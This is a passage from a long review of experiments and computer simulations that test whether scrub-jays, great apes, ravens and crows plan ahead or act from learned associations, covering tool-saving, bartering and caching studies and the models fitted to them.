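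Laboratories rarely have more birds to test. Amodio and colleagues had nine in the colony they could use, and they could not set up the apparatus in the other two colonies because those birds were in other studies. They recommend designs in which each hypothesis predicts a large effect, or in which each bird is tested several times. They tested each bird only once per experiment, and they conclude only that their results are inconsistent with very large effects of foresight or compensatory caching.

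### Hiding food from a sated thief

Studies of how jays respond to other jays have a similar record. Scrub-jays that had been watched while caching later moved their food, and Clayton and colleagues took this as evidence that the birds foresaw theft. *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, published in 2017, made the further claim that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays consider what the onlooker wants to eat. In the experiment, a jay watched another bird eat one of two foods, or its ordinary diet, for 15 minutes. The first jay then had 15 minutes to hide 50 pieces of each food while the other bird looked on. In a comparison condition, it had not seen what the onlooker ate.

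Because of specific satiety, an onlooker full of peanuts is less likely to steal peanuts, so a jay that understood this would benefit from hiding peanuts in front of it. If a jay does so only when it has seen the onlooker eat, the onlooker's behaviour during caching can't be the whole explanation.

Davies and colleagues (2024) list several studies in which Eurasian jays seemed to vary how they protected their caches, but say that later work did not replicate the findings. The onlooker studies are therefore poor evidence for foresight in Eurasian jays. The failed replications don't undermine the evidence that scrub-jays move food after being watched, which is a different behaviour in a different species.

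### Who has repeated the scrub-jay experiment?

Amodio and colleagues wrote that repeating both their own experiments in Eurasian jays and Raby's in scrub-jays was a crucial step. In discussing the breakfast test, two later reviews, Davies and Clayton (2024) and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), cite Raby's work on scrub-jays and Martin's on Canada jays, but no other scrub-jay experiment. Raby's positive result therefore still seems to depend on the original eight birds.

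The experiments on specific satiety have slightly more support, because Cheke and Clayton found a result in Eurasian jays similar to the one Correia and colleagues found in scrub-jays, though both studies came from Cambridge. Outside the crow family, the evidence that animals can act against a present appetite is mixed. Davies and Clayton report that squirrel monkeys succeeded at such a task, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. They also note that critics doubt whether either kind of test shows human-like foresight, and that some of the findings have failed to replicate.

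Repeating the work in scrub-jays would be slow. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, which tested memory and not planning, started with 11 hand-raised birds aged 7 to 17. Some would not store both foods and others stopped caching, and only four completed the training and took both tests. At that dropout rate, a repeat of the breakfast experiment would need to start with 22 birds to finish with the eight that Raby had.

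## Do apes, ravens and crows save tools for later use?

Even a perfect repetition of the breakfast experiment would not show whether the jays' skill extends beyond hiding food. Saving tools is not part of an inherited hoarding habit. Great apes don't live on stored food, and ravens did not evolve to save bottle caps until a person asks for them. An animal that saves such objects for later may have a more general ability to provide for the future.

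An animal has to learn what a tool does before researchers can test whether it saves the tool, and it usually learns this by getting food with it. When the test begins, the animal has therefore been rewarded for using the tool but not the other objects. Most of the dispute about apes, ravens and crows is about whether this history of reward is enough to explain their choices.

### Bonobos and orangutans at a locked container

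Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call of the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig ran the first of these experiments, published as *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of a container by pushing a thin plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, an ape could see the grapes, but a transparent panel blocked the slot. The room held the pipe and objects that did not fit the slot, which were a dowel, a dish and a bowl according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. The ape then had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it came back an hour later, the panel was gone, but it could get the grapes only if it had taken the pipe with it and brought it back.

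Three bonobos and three orangutans each had 16 trials. They succeeded in seven on average, with individual scores ranging from two to 15. The most successful was Dokana, a female orangutan. Mulcahy and Call then tested whether she and a bonobo called Kuno would keep the tool overnight, for 14 hours. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, Kuno succeeded in eight of 12 overnight trials and Dokana in more than half.

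A typical ape therefore failed more often than it succeeded. But the task has several steps, and an ape that carried objects around at random would seldom complete them all. One orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked.

In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice and chose their tool without seeing the apparatus. They still succeeded, so the sight of the reward could not have prompted the choice.

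The fourth experiment was the control. Apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests could take the hook from a room that held no apparatus. If they brought it back an hour later, the experimenters gave them a treat, although there was nothing to use the hook on. If the earlier apes had carried tools only because carrying them led to food, these apes should have learned to do the same, but most did not. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had saved tools for a future need, and that this ability began to develop more than 14 million years ago, in the common ancestor of all living great apes.

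The control is weaker than it looks, because reward can strengthen only behavior an animal already shows. An ape that left the hook behind got nothing, so it had no way to learn that bringing the hook back would be rewarded.

Daniel Povinelli, who studied chimpanzees at the University of Louisiana, raised a more general objection in Science News. The apes had used the pipe in training but had no experience with the other objects, which he said "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, as he would expect if they were gradually learning to connect having the pipe with getting grapes. However, slow improvement does not exclude foresight, because an ape cannot plan for its return until it has learned that it will return, and that may take a few rounds.

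### A hose or a piece of fruit

In 2008, Mathias and Helena Osvath of Lund University tested whether apes would give up a treat for a tool they could use later. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* reported that two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden learned to drink fruit soup from a container through a hose. Later, out of sight of the container, they had to choose between the hose and a piece of their favourite fruit. Both species could pass up the fruit and take the hose, which would bring them a larger reward later.

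An ape might do this without foresight if the hose had brought it so much soup that it now liked the hose itself more than a single piece of fruit. The Osvaths therefore tested whether the apes valued the hose as they would a treat. An ape that likes sweets wants a second one, but Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, report that these apes valued several identical hoses no more than one when they needed only one. In another test, the Osvaths offered objects that the apes had never seen before, and the apes tended to choose the one that would work as a hose. That object had never brought them soup. It presumably resembled the hose that had, and an animal's liking for one object can carry over to similar ones, but this explanation is more strained than the one for the original choice. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from three animals.

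Self-control tests may be a poor measure of foresight. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of research on animal memory, mentions the objection that in many environments a larger reward later is too uncertain to be worth waiting for. An animal that takes a smaller treat at once may be behaving sensibly for its species, whether or not it can imagine the future.

### Trading with people

Unlike a tool, which apes can use in the wild, a token is useful only if a person accepts it in exchange. In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to trade a certain kind of object for food, then let them collect these objects an hour before trading began. All the chimpanzees failed, although three saved a tool in a test like Mulcahy and Call's. Dufour and Sterck concluded that chimpanzees can plan, but only when the benefit depends on their own behaviour,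 not someone else's. Suddendorf and Corballis cited the failure as evidence that great apes have very limited foresight.

The result is equally hard to reconcile with the view that apes simply pick up whatever has brought them food. These chimpanzees had traded the objects for food many times in training but did not collect them when the trade was an hour away.

Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the task at Furuvik Zoo with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. They first checked that none of the apes particularly liked a strip of bent metal, then taught them to trade it for about a fifth of a banana. The apes learned this in five to 14 trials. In one version of the test, someone who had not taken part in the training let the ape take one object from a tray holding the metal strip and three worthless objects. Fifteen minutes later, the trader appeared in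 another place, out of sight of the first, and asked for the metal.

Manda, a young chimpanzee, chose the metal in nine of 13 trials and traded it every time. An ape picking at random from four objects would choose the metal about three times in 13 trials, and would choose it nine or more times in only about one in a thousand sets of 13 trials. Naong, the male orangutan, chose it 12 times and traded it 11 times. Dunja, the female orangutan, chose it in 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because each time she joined Naong after choosing and he took it from her.

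In the other version, which was closer to Dufour and Sterck's, the objects lay on the floor of a room that the ape could enter for 15 minutes with nobody present. Manda took the metal out in all 12 trials but traded it in only six. Naong entered eight times, came out with the metal seven times and traded it all seven times. The other chimpanzee, Maria-Magdalena, took the metal in seven of 12 trials, which is not clearly above chance, but always traded it when she had it. Dunja would not go in.

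Osvath and Persson suggest that experience may explain why the apes at Furuvik succeeded where Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed. Keepers at the zoo regularly give the apes food in exchange for objects that shouldn't be in the enclosure, so these apes may have learned that people are reliable trading partners. Dunja, who did worst, had arrived only a year earlier.

Osvath and Persson accept that choosing and trading could be separate habits, and they do not claim to have shown planning. An ape might take the metal from the tray because training had made it attractive, and hand it over later because a person was asking for it and the ape remembered having it. Manda's record fits this explanation quite well, since she chose wrongly in her first three trials and always correctly from the sixth onwards. Naong's fits less well because he chose the metal from the start, but he had been through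 the same training.

Results from monkeys complicate the learning explanation. Osvath and Persson cite one study in which capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the exchange task, and another in which long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after experimenters had taught them to in many small steps. Monkeys learn readily from reward, so if the task involved only an attractive object and a delay, they should do about as well as apes. They may lack foresight, or they may be less inclined to carry and keep objects.

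### Making a tool before it is needed

William Roberts and Miranda Feeney objected in 2009 that an ape may choose the right tool because it understands what the tool is good for, without thinking of a future occasion when it will use it. Bräuer and Call tried to answer this by giving apes only raw material, because an ape that is merely drawn to good tools has no reason to make one out of a useless piece of wood.

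Their apparatus had eight transparent tubes. The ape could push a grape out of a tube with a stick but lost the stick in doing so, so it needed a new one for every grape. The 25 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans they tested got two boards of soft wood, which they could bite into sticks. A panel blocked the tubes for eight minutes, and then the experimenter removed it for 120 or 50 seconds. In some trials all eight tubes held a grape, in others only one did, and in the rest the grapes lay on a table where the ape would be able to reach them by hand.

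The apes made sticks in advance mainly when they would need them, but they prepared fewer than two on average even when eight would have been useful. With 120 seconds at the tubes, they had little reason to prepare more, since a skilled ape could make a stick in five to ten seconds and eight in about a minute. They prepared no more when they had only 50 seconds, even though the shorter time gave them a reason to.

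The tubes and the grapes were in front of the apes while they worked on the wood, so the apes were preparing for a reward they could already see. Each ape also had at least 45 trials, enough to learn to bite wood when the tubes were full. The experiment is good evidence that apes prepare and that they fit the preparation to the task, but weaker evidence that they represent a future occasion.

A behavior that an orangutan developed without being taught may be more telling. In Mulcahy (2018), *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, a male who was raking in food with a tool began hanging it up between uses. Mulcahy then varied whether the orangutan could expect to need the tool again. The orangutan hung it up mostly when he could expect to reuse it, and rarely otherwise. However, the gap between uses was short, and the tool's unusual size or weight may have prompted him to hang it up.

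### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

Kabadayi and Osvath gave similar tests to five hand-raised adult ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. They do cache food, but Kabadayi and Osvath reasoned that an ability limited to caching would not help a raven choose a tool or a token.

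Four ravens took part in each version of the experiment. In the tool version, each bird had five trials to learn that a stone of a particular size released food from a box, and it also handled other objects that did not work. The next day it saw the baited box but had no stone, and then saw an experimenter take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless items. The box came back after another 15 minutes. In the bartering version, the birds first exchanged a bottle cap for food 35 times. Later, someone who had never bartered with them offered a tray that held the cap and three other objects. The usual trading partner appeared 15 minutes after they chose.

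Kabadayi and Osvath then lengthened the wait to 17 hours. In two further experiments they put a small treat on the tray beside the other objects, so a bird that took the stone or cap gave up food it could have eaten at once. The table shows the birds' combined choices.

| Experiment | Wait before use | Treat on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
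| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | Very short | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually kept what they had chosen and used it. In the first experiment they traded 111 of the 143 caps, and after the 17-hour wait they traded 23 of 24. When the tray held a treat but no stone or cap, they took the treat every time, so they did want it. One female found out how to open the box without the stone, so the experimenters left her out of the remaining tool tests.

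Kabadayi and Osvath based their case for planning largely on two findings. First, all eight first choices, four of the stone and four of the cap, were correct, although the birds had not yet experienced the delay in that version of the task. Birds choosing at random from four objects would manage this only about once in 65,000 attempts (a 1-in-4 chance eight times in a row), and these birds had no earlier results from the test to learn from. Second, the birds gave up the treat every time when the reward was close (experiment 4), but in only about three out of four trials when it was 15 minutes away (experiment 3). Kabadayi and Osvath argue that a bird that simply liked the stone would like it equally in both cases, so the birds must have taken into account how far off the reward was.

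They also say the ravens did at least as well as great apes and four-year-old children in a similar test. They suggest that planning evolved separately in birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago.

The ravens saved their stones and caps by caching them, so the test is not fully independent of food caching. Scrub-jays, which also belong to the crow family, hide stones when they have no suitable food, so a raven with a stone and nowhere to use it may hide it out of habit. Such a habit could explain why the ravens kept the stone, but not why they chose it over the three other objects.

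### When only one object has ever paid

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied to Kabadayi and Osvath within months. They objected that the stone and the cap were the only objects on the tray that the ravens had exchanged for food before. A bird that took whatever it had learned to value in training would therefore choose correctly without considering the future.

Psychologists have long known that objects and signals can gain value in this way, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) gives the example of a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food. The click becomes rewarding in itself, and the rabbit will learn new actions that produce only a click. Lind built this kind of learning into a computer simulation that reproduced the main patterns in the ape and raven results.

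The ravens' first choices rule out learning during the test, but they don't answer the objection, because the birds had already learned in training. Before a raven first saw the tray with the bottle cap, it had exchanged that cap for food 35 times and had handled the other objects without getting anything. The figure of one in 65,000 is the chance of getting this result by blind guessing, which nobody suggests the birds were doing.

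Conditioned reinforcement can also explain the longer wait and the rejected treat. A raven that values a cap in the evening can still value it the next morning without having thought ahead. And if the cap has regularly brought a large reward, a bird may well prefer it to a small treat.

Experiment 4 is harder to explain away, but it differed from experiment 3 in more than the length of the wait. The ravens walked past the box or the trading partner on their way to the tray, and having just seen one of them might have made the stone or cap more attractive. According to Lind, experiment 4 was also run last, after experiment 3 and then the 17-hour test, so the birds had had more rewarded trials with both objects by then. Foresight would produce a rise from three choices in four to every choice, but so could the extra practice.

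Tests on children show that this problem arises in practice. In 2018 Katherine Dickerson, James Ainge and Amanda Seed changed the usual spoon test so that two of the items children could choose from had previously led to something good, but only one of those two was still useful. Children aged five, six and seven chose the useful item more often than chance. Three- and four-year-olds did not, even though further tests showed that the four-year-olds remembered the earlier event. Most four-year-olds pass the ordinary version, in which only one item has led to something good before. Dickerson, Ainge and Seed concluded that this history accounts for a good part of their success.

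The study shows that passing a spoon test with a single rewarded item is not enough to demonstrate foresight, even in humans, who plan as adults. It does not prove that Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens lacked foresight, because a raven may not choose for the same reason as a four-year-old. Mulcahy and Call's main experiments share the weakness of using a single rewarded item, because the pipe was the only object the apes had used to get grapes.

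### Crows with more than one useful tool

The obvious remedy is to offer several tools that have all brought food, only one of which will be useful next time. In 2020 Markus Boeckle, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published a preregistered test of this kind on New Caledonian crows. Researchers from both sides of the dispute designed it together. Clayton had run the experiments on planning in scrub-jays, and Taylor and Suddendorf had recently criticised the raven study.

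The crows first learned that they would see a baited apparatus, choose from five objects five minutes later, and be able to use the apparatus ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw one of two apparatuses, each of which needed a different tool. The objects included tools that had been useful before and a piece of food that the crows did not value highly. For each apparatus, they chose the tool that would work on it.

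A simple liking for rewarded objects cannot produce this result. In an invented example, a hook works on a red box and a stone on a blue one, and both have brought a crow the same amount of meat. A crow that chooses only by how much it values each object will be wrong about half the time, whichever box it saw. To choose correctly and consistently, it has to connect its choice with the box that will be available.

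The crow saw the box that will be available five minutes earlier, so it could succeed with a learned rule such as "after seeing the red box, take the hook". It would need to remember the box for five minutes, but not to imagine itself using the hook ten minutes later. The breakfast experiment had the same ambiguity. In a better test, the crow would have to work out which box was coming without having just seen it.

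New Caledonian crows also make and use tools in the wild, and *Why might animals remember?* cites an experiment in which they used one tool to get another in a three-step sequence. An inherited disposition to use tools might help them in this task, as a disposition to cache might help jays. This possibility makes the study a less clean test of general foresight than the raven study, although it controls much better for reward.

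### Needs that the animal does not yet feel

Zentall treats the ape and raven results, along with those from scrub-jays, as inconsistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. That seems too strong, because the experimenters did not make the animals' appetite differ between choosing a tool and using it. A raven that refuses a small treat comes closer to contradicting the hypothesis, because it resists a present temptation, but it does so to get more food.

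Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tested the hypothesis more directly in 2006. They offered two squirrel monkeys a choice between one date and four, and at first the monkeys took four. Dates make monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters removed the water before each choice. They returned it after half an hour if the monkey had taken one date, but after three hours if it had taken four. The monkeys gradually came to prefer the single date, although they were not thirsty when they chose. The rats and rhesus macaques given such tests did not change their preference.

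The monkeys' change of preference is evidence against the hypothesis in the same sense as the behaviour of Correia's jays, and it has the same weakness. The monkeys changed only after being thirsty repeatedly, so the unpleasant wait may have weakened their habit of taking four dates. That kind of learning is difficult when the delay lasts hours, but rats can learn to avoid the taste of a poison that makes them ill hours later.

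### Outside the test room

The objection about reward would not fully apply to animals that prepare for the future without training. The best-known case is a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo who threw stones at visitors. Mathias Osvath reported in 2009 that the chimpanzee gathered stones in the morning, before visitors arrived, and piled them on the side of his island that faced the public. He also broke discs off the concrete in his enclosure and added them to the piles. He was calm while he collected the stones but agitated when he threw them.

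Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, describe how a chimpanzee that had been throwing stones for years later hid stones. They argue that he was helping to bring about a new event, not merely preparing for one that had occurred regularly in the past, and suggest that he may have recombined memories of earlier events into an imagined one. They interpret the hiding as a way of deceiving visitors, while Bräuer and Call say that he apparently hid the stones under hay to stop caretakers from taking them away. Both interpretations involve some foresight, but nobody can say how much this one animal had learned from the results of earlier throws. Experimenters could not control what he experienced or repeat the episode with other apes.

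In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of 48 bonobos in two groups at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They placed a log with food in its holes in the groups' forested enclosures and watched the bonobos over several months. None of the bonobos had been seen using sticks to extract food before, but 34 used tools at the log. Twenty-eight of the 48 arrived at least once carrying a tool or material for making one, and they did so more often as the experiment went on. Zanutto and colleagues count this as evidence of planning.

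Some of the carrying may not have been planned. In one group, a female called Ndjili arrived with suitable material on the first day, before the observers had recorded any attempt at tool use there, and did not make a tool from it. The first bonobo to bring material in the other group did not make one either. Bonobos at this sanctuary drag branches about for other reasons, so a few would probably reach the log with a usable stick by accident. Learning explains why these arrivals became more frequent, which accident does not, since a bonobo that had once arrived with a stick and got food might be more inclined to bring one again. To tell planning from habit, an observer could check whether the bonobos stopped bringing sticks as soon as they saw that the log was empty or gone.

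There are also signs that wild apes look a day ahead. Male orangutans make long calls that carry through the forest, and *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that these calls indicate the direction a male will travel over roughly the next day, and that other orangutans adjust their movements accordingly. The researchers consider this strong evidence of planning, whatever mechanism the males use. But a male that had already settled on a direction, and kept calling and moving that way, would produce much the same pattern.

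In a study published in 2014, Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five wild female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast for 275 full days, in periods when fruit was scarce. The females left their sleeping nests earlier, often while the forest was still dark, when they were going to breakfast on figs and other fruit that runs out quickly. They left especially early when that fruit was far away. The evening before, they had also tended to build their nests in the direction of those fruit trees.

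A chimpanzee could learn that figs are gone by mid-morning and follow a rule to set out early on fig days. That would explain part of this, but not the effect of distance, which is the stronger evidence because leaving earlier for a more distant tree means allowing for the length of the journey. The effect could also arise because chimpanzees that happen to wake early have time to reach trees further away, but then it should appear with any fruit, and Janmaat and colleagues found it mainly with the kinds that other animals would soon strip from the tree. Their study could not show what the females had in mind when they built their nests, but unlike the laboratory studies, it did not depend on an object that people had taught the animals to value.

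## Can learning without foresight produce the same behaviour?

In nearly every experiment with jays, apes and ravens, the main alternative to foresight is that the animals learned from the consequences of their actions. When this explanation is given only in words, a critic can suppose that learning was fast wherever the findings require it and slow wherever they don't. A computer simulation leaves less room for this, because its programmer has to decide how much each experience changes what the animal does. Brea and colleagues simulated the jay experiments in this way, and Lind simulated Mulcahy and Call's experiments with apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's with ravens.

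### A jay in a computer

Brea and colleagues call their main simulation the Plastic Caching Model, where "plastic" means changeable. They translated 28 published experiments into a small programming language with commands for adding a tray, covering it, pilfering from it or spoiling its contents. Eleven experiments tested memory for caches, eleven tested whether jays adjust what they store, five tested specific satiety and one was a control. From the papers they took 1,568 figures, such as the average number of items hidden and the results of statistical tests. They then searched for model settings that made groups of simulated jays produce similar figures.

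A simulated jay can eat, hide an item in a tray, probe a tray for food or do something unrelated. It considers one of these actions at random and carries it out with a probability equal to its preference for that action, a number from 0 to 1. Otherwise it considers another. Its preferences depend on its hunger, its memory of what it has hidden and a set of caching weights.

In the model, the jay has a separate hunger value for each food. Eating peanuts lowers its hunger for peanuts but not for kibble, an effect called specific satiety. Once the peanuts have left the stomach, hunger for them rises back towards 1. The hungrier a jay is for a food, the more inclined it is both to eat it and to hide it.

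The memory has seven layers of simulated neurons, which record what the jay hid in each place and how long ago. Hiding a worm in a red tray links that tray to the "worm" neuron in the first layer. Each day the link moves up a layer until it reaches the fifth, which covers ages of four to seven days. The sixth covers seven to 15 days, and the seventh covers anything older. When the jay sees the red tray again, the link activates a worm neuron, and that neuron's layer gives the age of the cache.

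Each of these neurons also has a weight for how fresh food of that kind and age has turned out to be:

new weight = old weight + rate × (result − old weight)

The result is 1 for fresh food and 0 for spoiled food. Suppose the learning rate is 0.6 and a jay starts with a weight of 1 for three-day-old crickets. One spoiled cricket lowers the weight to 0.4 and a second lowers it to 0.16. The weight applies to three-day-old crickets in any tray, so the jay will also avoid them in a tray it has not reopened. The model thus reproduces the experiment in which jays avoided the crickets in a third tray after finding spoiled ones in the first two.

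Zentall suggested that jays might know which food is good without remembering the day they stored it. The model is a working simulation of such a bird. Nobody has found these layers in a real bird's brain, and Brea and colleagues describe other networks that could also keep track of age. In *Remembering the “when”*, Brea, Modirshanechi and Gerstner tested such networks with about 20,000 simulated acts of caching, three foods and 1,000 hiding places, far more than a laboratory jay faces.

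### How the caching weights change

Each combination of a food and a tray has a caching weight between 0 and 1. The higher the weight, the more the jay prefers to hide that food there. In simplified form, the weight changes by three rules:

- When a probe finds the food gone: new weight = old weight × (1 − a)
- When a probe finds fresh food: new weight = old weight + b × appetite × (1 − old weight)
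- While the jay is very hungry for a food in the presence of a hiding place, the weight for that food there rises slowly towards 1.

Here a and b are learning rates, and appetite is how much the jay wants to eat that food when it finds it. Spoiled food lowers the weight as missing food does, but at its own rate.

Take the pilfered tray in the experiment by de Kort and colleagues. The jays could hide worms in tray A while a cover blocked tray B. A day later, one group found A empty and its worms in B, while the other group found its worms where it had left them. After two rounds, both groups could choose between the trays. As an invented example, let A start with a weight of 0.6 and B with 0.4, let a be 0.1, and let a jay probe A five times at each return. If all five probes fail, A's weight falls to

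0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 0.35

and after the second return it is about 0.21. If the probes succeed, and each closes a tenth of the gap to 1, A's weight rises to about 0.76 and then 0.86. Leaving B at 0.4 for simplicity, a jay that divides its worms in proportion to the weights puts a third of them in A if A was pilfered and two thirds if it was not.

The example also shows how a habit can change after one or two recoveries. A jay learns separately from each probe, so it may learn five or ten times in one return to a tray.

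Because a jay's appetite affects how much it learns from the food it finds, the model can reproduce the experiments in which jays stored food they did not want at the time. Suppose a jay that is full of peanuts hides two peanuts and eight pieces of kibble, and is full of kibble when it returns. Let both weights be 0.5, let b be 0.2, and let its appetite on returning be 0.9 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble. Each peanut it finds closes 18 per cent of the gap between the weight for peanuts and 1, but each piece of kibble closes only 2 per cent of the gap for kibble. The weight for peanuts rises to 0.66 and the weight for kibble only to 0.57, although the jay found four times as many pieces of kibble as peanuts. If hunger has little enough effect on what the jay hides next time, it will favour peanuts even when it is full of them. The same rule works for two trays and two future appetites, because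 each food has its own weight in each tray.

### Breakfast without recovery

The two rules about probing cannot explain the breakfast experiment, because those jays had never gone back to a cache. Brea and colleagues explain it with the hunger rule, a version of compensatory caching.

A jay wakes up very hungry after a night without food. In the compartment with breakfast it eats, its hunger drops, and the caching weight hardly changes. In the bare compartment it stays hungry for two hours while the weight rises. Let the weight for pine nuts start at 0.2 in both compartments, and let each hungry morning close a third of the gap to 1. Over three mornings, the weight for the bare compartment goes from 0.2 to 0.47, 0.64 and 0.76. On the sixth evening, the jay puts this share of its nuts there:

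0.76 / (0.76 + 0.2) = about 0.79

The real jays put 75 per cent there. Other invented numbers would give another share, so only the direction of the preference matters.

Combining the rules also resolves the conflict between compensatory caching and mnemonic association over a pilfered tray. In the model, hunger raises a tray's weight slowly, while failed searches lower it quickly. At the rate in the breakfast example, 20 hungry minutes beside the pilfered tray would raise its weight only from 0.35 to about 0.40, still well below the original 0.6. During a two-hour wait with no caches to probe, no such failures offset the effect of hunger.

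The hunger rule might explain why the Eurasian jays that Amodio and colleagues tested spread their food evenly. In the model, the rule applies only when hunger is above 0.99. With the quickest return of appetite that Brea and colleagues allow, a jay that starts out full needs about 230 minutes without food to reach that level. The Eurasian jays had gone without their normal food for about an hour and a half before each 15-minute visit. A simulated jay treated like this would never become hungry enough for the rule to apply, and would have no reason to prefer one compartment. This follows from the published equations, but Brea and colleagues do not report it, and they set both the threshold and the range for appetite by hand.

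The rule makes a clear prediction for the Canada jays, which went through the same procedure as the scrub-jays. Their behaviour did not match it, though six birds may have been too few to test the prediction.

### A simulated jay that replays the past

Brea and colleagues also built a Planning-By-Replay Model to compare learning with foresight. Its simulated jays have the same hunger and memory for caches, but instead of changeable caching weights they have a record of past episodes, which includes the trays that were present, how hungry the bird was and what it found when it probed.

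Before such a jay hides a worm in tray A, it looks for the earlier occasions that best match its three most recent episodes. It follows the record forward from each match for up to six episodes, in effect assuming that the same events will follow again, and checks what happened at tray A. A record of finding the tray robbed or the food spoiled lowers its preference for hiding the worm there, while a record of finding fresh food or being hungry there raises it. Outcomes further along the record can count for less.

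Two models reproduce the jays' avoidance of tray A in de Kort's experiment, and real jays could be doing what either one describes. In the Plastic Caching model, failed probes at recovery lower a number, which makes the jay avoid the tray later. In the replay model, the jay avoids the tray because it replays the earlier theft when it is about to cache a worm.

The Plastic Caching Model fitted at least as well as the Planning-By-Replay Model across all 28 experiments. Brea and colleagues conclude that the experiments can be explained without mental time travel.

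They also removed parts of the Plastic Caching Model to see what each did. Hunger alone was enough for the five experiments on specific satiety. Without the memory, the model did much worse on the memory experiments, and with fixed caching weights it did worse only on the planning experiments. A jay in this model therefore needs much more than a simple habit, because it can learn the right lesson from an empty tray only if it remembers what it hid, where and how long ago.

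### How impressive is the fit?

A model with many adjustable settings can easily match a small set of results. Even the simplest version, with no hunger, memory or learning, has eight characteristics that vary between birds, and Brea and colleagues fitted two numbers for each. One of Raby's experiments has only five figures to match, so a good fit to it is weak evidence by itself. Comparing versions is more informative, because a simulated bird with fixed weights can't learn to avoid a tray, whatever its settings.

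The model can explain both the breakfast result and the pilfered tray, but Brea and colleagues had to fit almost every experiment separately, adjusting the strength of each rule. This makes its explanation of the conflict between hunger and failure weaker than it looks.

They also judged the models on the experiments they had used for fitting. Fitting the settings to some experiments and predicting the rest would be a stricter test. All 28 experiments come from papers that Clayton co-wrote, so the simulations could at best reproduce the results of one group of researchers.

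The hunger rule is the most obvious case of a part added to fit known results. *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019) presented an earlier version of the model, which covered 22 of the experiments with a different rule. In that version, the preference for hiding a food in a place fell if that food was plentiful there, just as a jay has no need to hide pine seeds on a pine tree. In the 2023 model, the weight instead rises where the jay goes hungry. Both versions could account for the breakfast results, which suggests that we can't tell from those results which rule a jay follows, if either.

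Planning-By-Replay is also only one way to plan. A jay might know that a certain compartment never has breakfast, and use that fact without recalling any particular morning. This would be model-based learning, which Brea and colleagues did not simulate. They acknowledge that other models of mental time travel are possible. One of these might have fitted the experiments better than the Plastic Caching Model did.

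### How a stone comes to be worth having

Lind's simulation tests whether conditioned reinforcement can explain why an animal picks up a tool or token that cannot bring it food for another 15 minutes or 17 hours. Under this explanation, the animal picks up the object because the object itself has become rewarding.

Lind used a learning model that he had developed with Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda. It keeps two kinds of value. One is the value of doing something in a given situation, such as picking up a stone when there is a stone to pick up. The other is the value of the situation itself, such as being in front of the box. After each step, both move a fifth of the way towards the same target:

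new value of the action = old value + 0.2 × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

new value of the situation = old value + 0.2 × (reward + value of what comes next − old value)

In the raven experiment, the steps were to pick up the stone, come to the box, drop the stone in and get food. Lind gave the food a reward value of 6. All actions started with a value of 1, and situations can start with a value of 0.

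On the first training trial, the raven picks up the stone and comes to a box that has no value yet, so the value of picking up the stone does not rise. The raven then uses the stone and gets food, which raises the value of the box from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, the box is already worth 1.2, so the value of picking up the stone begins to rise. After eight trials, the fewest that a raven had with the stone, the box is worth about 5 and picking up the stone about 3.1. Handling the useless objects without reward lowers the value of picking them up, from 1 to about 0.33 after the five such experiences that Lind assumed.

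The probability of each choice is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its value. For a tray with one stone and three useless objects, this gives the stone

e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3 × e^0.33) = about 0.85

After 35 training trials, the number the ravens had with the bottle cap, the probability is about 0.99. The real ravens chose the stone in 50 of 56 trials, or 89 per cent, and the cap in 143 of 144. This calculation leaves out the small penalty that Lind gave to each action and whatever the birds learned during the tests. But it shows how a bird could choose the right object at its first opportunity without thinking ahead to the return of the box or the trader.

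The explanation works only if situations can gain value. Otherwise, the box is worth nothing to a raven that has just picked up a stone. The value of picking up stones then falls to about 0.17 after eight trials, and the raven chooses the stone about 22 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Lind also simulated this simpler kind of learning. It did not reproduce the results of either study, and the simulated ravens came to prefer the small treat.

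With conditioned reinforcement, an animal can refuse the treat without a separate capacity for self-control. Lind gave the treat a value of 2, and with enough training the learned values of the stone and the cap can exceed that. He points out that bluegill sunfish, shore crabs and great tits also learn to reject poor prey when better prey is common, and thinks this may be the same process. The long wait matters little because these learned values last. A dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket for a reward still knows how to do it the next day.

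### Where the simulated animals differed from real ones

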